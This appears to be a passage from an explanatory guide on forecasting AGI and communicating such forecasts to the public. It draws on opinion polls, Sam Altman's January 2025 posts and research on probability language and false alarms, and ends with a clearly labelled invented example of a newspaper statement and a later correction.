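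OpenAI's plan to automate its own research is another useful sign. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, Altman set a goal in October 2025 of "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, and said he would rather define that than look for a definition of AGI that satisfies everyone. An earlier goal was an automated research "intern" by September 2026, and Latent Space reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in August that Astra met it. One of the newsletter's summaries describes the intern as able to run experiments that would take a human researcher about a week.

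Pachocki was judging his own company's work, but other people could check this claim more easily than a claim about AGI. They could give the system 50 research tasks of that length, chosen by someone outside OpenAI, and count how many results a senior researcher would accept. If the system did well, that would justify a higher probability of meeting the March 2028 goal. Meeting that goal would still be different from reaching AGI, since a system could be excellent at AI research and poor at other work, such as accounting.

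A forecast due within a few months is worth reviewing monthly, then weekly near the deadline. For long-range AGI dates, a quarterly review is usually enough, with an extra one when something listed under "what would change it" happens. The *AI 2027* group updates its timelines about quarterly. Someone whose AGI date moves by years after every product launch is probably giving the launches too much weight.

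## Telling the public what to expect

A student choosing a course or a council choosing software will probably never look up a benchmark or keep a forecast log, so they rely on what journalists, officials, researchers and company spokespeople tell them about AGI. Anyone who speaks to the public about AGI needs to know what listeners already expect, because the same sentence can calm one audience and alarm another.

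### What Americans expect of AI

In August 2026, Anthropic asked the public and its own staff many of the same questions about the future of AI. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of US adults and 91% of the staff who responded expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030.

*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (Park, 2026) summarises the full report in Korean. The polling firm Morning Consult questioned 10,980 adults, and 1,334 employees answered an internal poll. Both groups saw eight tasks, from everyday email to a Nobel-level discovery, and said when they expected AI to match a skilled professional at each one. The question was about ability, so people who answered "by 2030" may not expect anyone to be using AI that way by then.

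The 39% excludes adults who answered "don't know", 12% to 21% of the sample depending on the question. Counting them would lower the figure to between 31% and 34%. The result was also slightly out of date when Anthropic published it in October, because a repeat survey of 7,613 adults in late September had already found 44%.

The two groups largely agreed about what AI can do now. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. They disagreed mainly about speed. On average, American workers thought AI would be able to do 28% of their working hours by 2030, while Anthropic's staff said 75%. Experience may explain part of this gap. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff said it cuts the time for a task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the other adults. But the staff also have a stake in the company's success, and METR's trial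 with programmers showed that people can badly misjudge the time AI saves them.

Most other polls from autumn 2026 asked how people feel about AI, not when they expect something to happen. The table's figures come from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), and *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026), which compares five surveys.

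| Pollster | People asked | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | 2,140 adults, 24–28 September | Speed of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, about 25% about right, 8% too slow |
| Quinnipiac | Adults nationwide, September | Whether future AI could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 25% not so concerned or not at all |
| Pew | 3,488 adults, 22–28 June | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% more excited, 37% in between |

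The answer options a survey offers affect its results considerably. Only 9% of Pew's respondents gave the positive answer, but many took the middle option. Quinnipiac asked whether AI will do more good or more harm in people's daily lives, with no middle option, and 34% said more good. A critic could accurately quote the 9%, and a company the 34%. All five surveys that Roser compares found more negative views than positive.

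Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Someone who puts the chance at 1% can still be very concerned, so a headline saying that 73% of Americans expect AI to threaten humanity would misreport the poll. Similarly, people who answer "too fast" don't necessarily want development to stop. When Quinnipiac asked what AI companies should do, 47% said they should slow down, and 30% said they should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety.

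Roser excluded polls of online panels that anyone can join. In one such poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but when Pew put the question to a randomly recruited panel, only 3% did. People also sign up for the Morning Consult panel used in the Anthropic survey, so its 39% is less reliable than you might expect from a sample of almost 11,000.

National averages can also hide political differences. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned that AI could end humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% now, while the share of conservatives hardly changed, going from 45% to 44%.

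People are also pessimistic about jobs. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) describes an October survey of over 7,300 adults, who expected AI to speed up economic growth but not to create jobs. *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (Lippert, 2026) reports similar pessimism in a survey of 37 countries. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. When an AI company's chief executive announces that AGI is near, many listeners will distrust the speaker and take the announcement as bad news.

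### Altman's post of January 2025

In January 2025 Sam Altman tried to lower expectations that he had helped to raise. Early that month he wrote on his blog that OpenAI was confident it knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it", that AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025, and that the company was beginning to aim for superintelligence. He gave a date only for the agents, but TechRadar's *Sam Altman predicts artificial superintelligence (AGI) will happen this year* turned this into a forecast of AGI in 2025 and treated AGI and superintelligence as the same thing.

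Rumours then spread that OpenAI had already built AGI in secret. *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations* (Nolan, 2025) traces them partly to the writer Gwern Branwen, who suggested that OpenAI's models might be close to improving themselves. Branwen's evidence included strangely cheerful posts by OpenAI's staff. On 17 January Noam Brown, a leading OpenAI researcher, complained about "vague AI hype" and said that plenty of research problems remained unsolved.

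Two days later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain — Coming soon* (2025) reported that a top company, possibly OpenAI, would soon announce "Ph.D.-level super-agents". It added that Altman would brief government officials behind closed doors on 30 January. Fortune (2025) called the article "rather breathless".

On 20 January, Altman posted that "twitter hype is out of control again". He wrote, "we are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it", and asked his followers to "cut your expectations 100x!" The next day he was at the White House to announce Stargate, a plan to invest $500 billion in data centres over four years, and OpenAI again named AGI as a goal.

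These statements don't contradict one another, since a company can know how to build something without having built it. The two denials in the post were also clear, and the first was easy to check. OpenAI did not release AGI in February. In the two weeks after the post, it released a web-browsing agent, a small reasoning model and a tool that wrote research reports.

The request to cut expectations by a factor of 100 was much less helpful, because its meaning depended on what each follower expected. Someone who expected only a somewhat better chatbot had no reason to cut anything, while someone who thought AGI was one month away would, taking Altman literally, now expect it in 100 months, or May 2033. In the same month as his request, Altman had suggested that AGI might arrive during a presidential term that would end more than four years before that date.

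Nobody seems to have surveyed Altman's followers before and after the post, so the only evidence of its effect is the press coverage. Nolan reported that Altman had shut down the hype, but the same article repeated his recent promises and added "superintelligence in a few thousand days", which he had written the previous September. Windows Central suggested that the post might offer a "roadmap" to when AGI would arrive, though the post only ruled out AGI arriving the following month. Both enthusiasts and sceptics could find something to quote in Altman's January statements.

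The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter about AI, had accused Altman of the same thing a year earlier, when he told journalists at Davos that GPT-5 would "be okay". It argued that AI executives deliberately raise expectations and then calm them. This is a guess about their motives, and Altman had an ordinary reason to deny a false rumour. His post would have been more useful to readers if it had kept the two denials, described what OpenAI was about to release, and replaced "100x" with his probability of AGI by a particular year.

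### How people read ranges and words

Speakers often leave out uncertainty because they fear that admitting it will make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues tested whether it does in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Some people read a figure by itself, some saw it with a numerical range, and others read that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower. People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words. The figures described the present, on subjects such as immigration, so the results may not apply fully to forecasts.

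People attach different probabilities to words such as "likely". In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

Readers also take strong probability words to mean something less extreme than the writer intended. For *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (2014), David Budescu and colleagues asked people in 24 countries to put numbers on such words in sentences from the United Nations climate panel. The panel uses "very likely" for a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" for one below 10%. People typically gave numbers closer to 50% than the panel intended.

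People understand probability phrases much better when the numbers appear beside the words. In *Verbal probabilities* (2019), Bonnie Wintle and colleagues showed 924 people sentences containing such phrases. With no guidance, people's interpretations matched the official meaning 32% of the time. This rose to 66% when the range appeared in brackets right after the phrase. A table that people had to click to open, or a note that appeared under the mouse pointer, made little difference. "AGI is unlikely by 2028 (20–45%)" is therefore much clearer than "AGI is unlikely by 2028" with a glossary at the back.

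Even a clear date may change public opinion less than the speaker hopes. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?*, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults and randomly assigned some to read that transformative AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. The short timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but hardly changed when they expected job losses or whether they supported measures such as retraining.

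People may have disbelieved the forecasts, or they may not have known what to do about them. An experiment on inflation makes the second explanation more plausible. For *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) randomly divided about 4,000 Americans into four groups. One group read about recent inflation, one talked to an AI assistant for up to five minutes about what inflation meant for their budgets, one did both, and one did neither. The assistant mostly advised people to spend less. This advice changed how their expectations affected their spending but left their uncertainty and their understanding of economics largely unchanged. The researchers conclude that people "may know what will happen without knowing what to do about it".

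If the same is true of AI, a speaker who wants people to prepare should give practical advice as well as a date. Advice also makes a wrong forecast more harmful, so it should be advice that still makes sense if the forecast fails. Learning to use AI at work, unlike leaving medical school, is a reasonable precaution under almost any forecast.

### The costs of claiming too much or too little

Overclaiming wastes money and effort when people act on it. A hospital system that had stopped training radiologists in 2016, as Geoffrey Hinton advised, would have been short of them within a few years. Lawmakers who expect AGI next year may rush through rules for the systems they have heard about, then have to apply them to very different ones. People who acted on a claim that proved wrong may ignore the next one, even if it is much better supported.

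Underclaiming leaves people unprepared. When the European Commission proposed its AI Act in 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models such as the one behind ChatGPT. Lawmakers had to add them after the technology had reached millions of people. The harm can be far worse when the danger is immediate. In March 2009, after months of small tremors, an Italian official told the people of L'Aquila that there was no danger. Six days later an earthquake killed more than 300 people. It would have been accurate to tell them that a large earthquake was unlikely but that they should be ready to leave their homes quickly.

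It can be right to warn about something that probably won't happen. If preparing costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, then preparing is worthwhile when the probability $p$ of the event satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{L}$$

Suppose a labour ministry could spend $2 million designing an emergency retraining scheme, which would save $100 million if AI eliminated a large number of office jobs within two years. The scheme is worth designing if the chance of those job losses is above 2%. At 5%, the ministry spends $2 million to save an expected $5 million. If the scheme takes a year to design, the ministry has to start before the jobs disappear to have it ready in time.

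The objection to warning early is that people stop listening. If a ministry gives ten warnings about unrelated events, each with a 5% chance, there is a 60% chance that none of them happens. The ministry would then look foolish even though every warning was accurate.

There is some evidence that people respond less to warnings after repeated false alarms. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found that American tornadoes killed more people where a larger share of past warnings had been false. A one-standard-deviation increase in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more expected deaths. The study was observational, so other differences between places could explain part of this.

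Stating the probability of an event may limit the damage from false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn had people decide each night whether to salt a town's roads, with advice that was sometimes a false alarm. Making false alarms slightly rarer had no significant effect on whether people followed the advice. Adding the probability of frost made people more willing to follow it and improved their decisions.

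Probabilities can also get lost as a warning passes between people. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an army base, experts' private estimates of the chance of a pandemic ranged from 2% to 20%, according to Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg's *The Swine Flu Affair* (1978). But the health secretary wrote to the budget director of evidence that there "will be" a major epidemic that autumn. The government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No epidemic came, and the government stopped the programme in December after some of those vaccinated developed a rare nerve disorder. Making the vaccine early was defensible even if the chance of a pandemic was only 5%, but publishing that estimate would have made it easier for the government to store the vaccine and wait for a second outbreak before using it.

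Officials who warn about AGI could likewise start with measures that are cheap and easy to reverse, and say what evidence would justify more expensive ones.

### How to write a public statement

A statement about a claim that AGI is near should contain six things:

1. The restated claim, with a named system and a result that outsiders could recognise.
2. A probability and a date, with the name of whoever made the estimate.
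3. The best evidence for the claim and the best evidence against it. If one side is much stronger, the statement should say so, because one quotation from each side suggests an even dispute.
4. The interest of the person making the claim, and the speaker's own if they have one.
5. What would change the estimate, in both directions.
6. A date on which the speaker will review it in public.

Journalists without a forecast of their own can ask whoever made the claim for a probability and report any refusal to give one. They can also use a published panel's figure, as long as they include the question the panel answered. Researchers can usually be more confident about what they measured than about what it means for AGI, so it helps to state the two separately. Most of the audience probably distrusts a company spokesperson, who will do better to cite a test that outsiders can repeat than to try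 to sound sincere.

Here is an invented headline about an invented company:

> **AGI in six months: AI boss says your office job is finished**

In the article, the head of Northgate AI tells investors that by the end of June its system will do "anything an office worker does". Using the six points, a reporter could write this instead. **All the numbers are invented.**

> Northgate AI expects its office system to do any computer-based office task by 30 June 2027. We take this to mean that independent reviewers would find its work at least as good as an experienced employee's on nine in ten tasks from a list written in advance. Our technology desk puts the chance of that at about 5%, or 1 in 20. Experts judged the system's work equal to or better than a professional's in 70% of short assignments, but clients would have accepted only 15% of its longer projects. Northgate is trying to raise money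 this month. We would raise our estimate to about 20% if clients accepted half of the longer projects in a new test, and lower it to 2% if the next version did no better than this one. We will report the outcome on 1 July 2027.

Many people read only the headline, so the probability belongs there. A headline could be "AI firm seeking investors says it will match office workers by June. We give it a 1 in 20 chance".

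Accurate details can make a headline interesting, though an editor may be right that fewer people will click on the new one. For example, "AI can now do 15% of these freelance jobs. Could it do yours?" contains no prediction about June, and most readers would learn something from it.

### How to correct a failed forecast

The newspaper should first decide whether its forecast was a mistake. If Northgate succeeded in June, that alone wouldn't prove the 5% wrong. The newspaper should check whether it overlooked evidence available in December, and how its other 5% forecasts have turned out.

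When an outcome that forecasters called unlikely happens, they seem to lose less credibility if they gave a number. Sarah Jenkins, Adam Harris and Murray Lark tested this in *When unlikely outcomes occur* (2019) by telling people that an outcome had been predicted to be unlikely, and then that it had happened. Forecasters lost the least credibility when the prediction was a number, either a single figure or a range, and more when it was only a word such as "unlikely".

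A forecaster who withdraws a mistaken claim should also explain what happened instead and why they had expected something else, because people may keep relying on the claim after it is withdrawn. In an experiment that Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert published in 1994, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Many people still blamed the paint and gas when they answered questions about the fire. They did so less often if the correction gave another cause, such as arson.

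When Kevin Weil deleted his post about GPT-5 and the Erdős problems, people who had already seen it were left without an explanation from him. Nvidia handled its ARC-AGI-3 announcement better, keeping the post online with an editor's note about the new wording. The *AI 2027* forecasters were also open about the error in their published curve.

A correction also needs to reach the people who saw the forecast, which usually means publishing it in the same place and making it as prominent. If Northgate had succeeded, the newspaper could print this on 1 July:

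> In December we gave Northgate AI a 5% chance of matching office workers by the end of June. It has done so, according to reviewers who compared its work with employees' on 200 tasks. We relied too heavily on a test of how an older version of the system handled freelance projects. The company had told us about the newer version, and we should have asked to see it tested. We have raised our estimate for its next goal, running a small firm's accounts without help, from 10% to 35%. Our December article is still online, with this note at the top.

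The newspaper should publish its review even if Northgate fails, although a story about something that didn't happen will attract fewer readers. If it reviews only the forecasts that were wrong, or only those that were right, readers can't judge how much to trust the next one.
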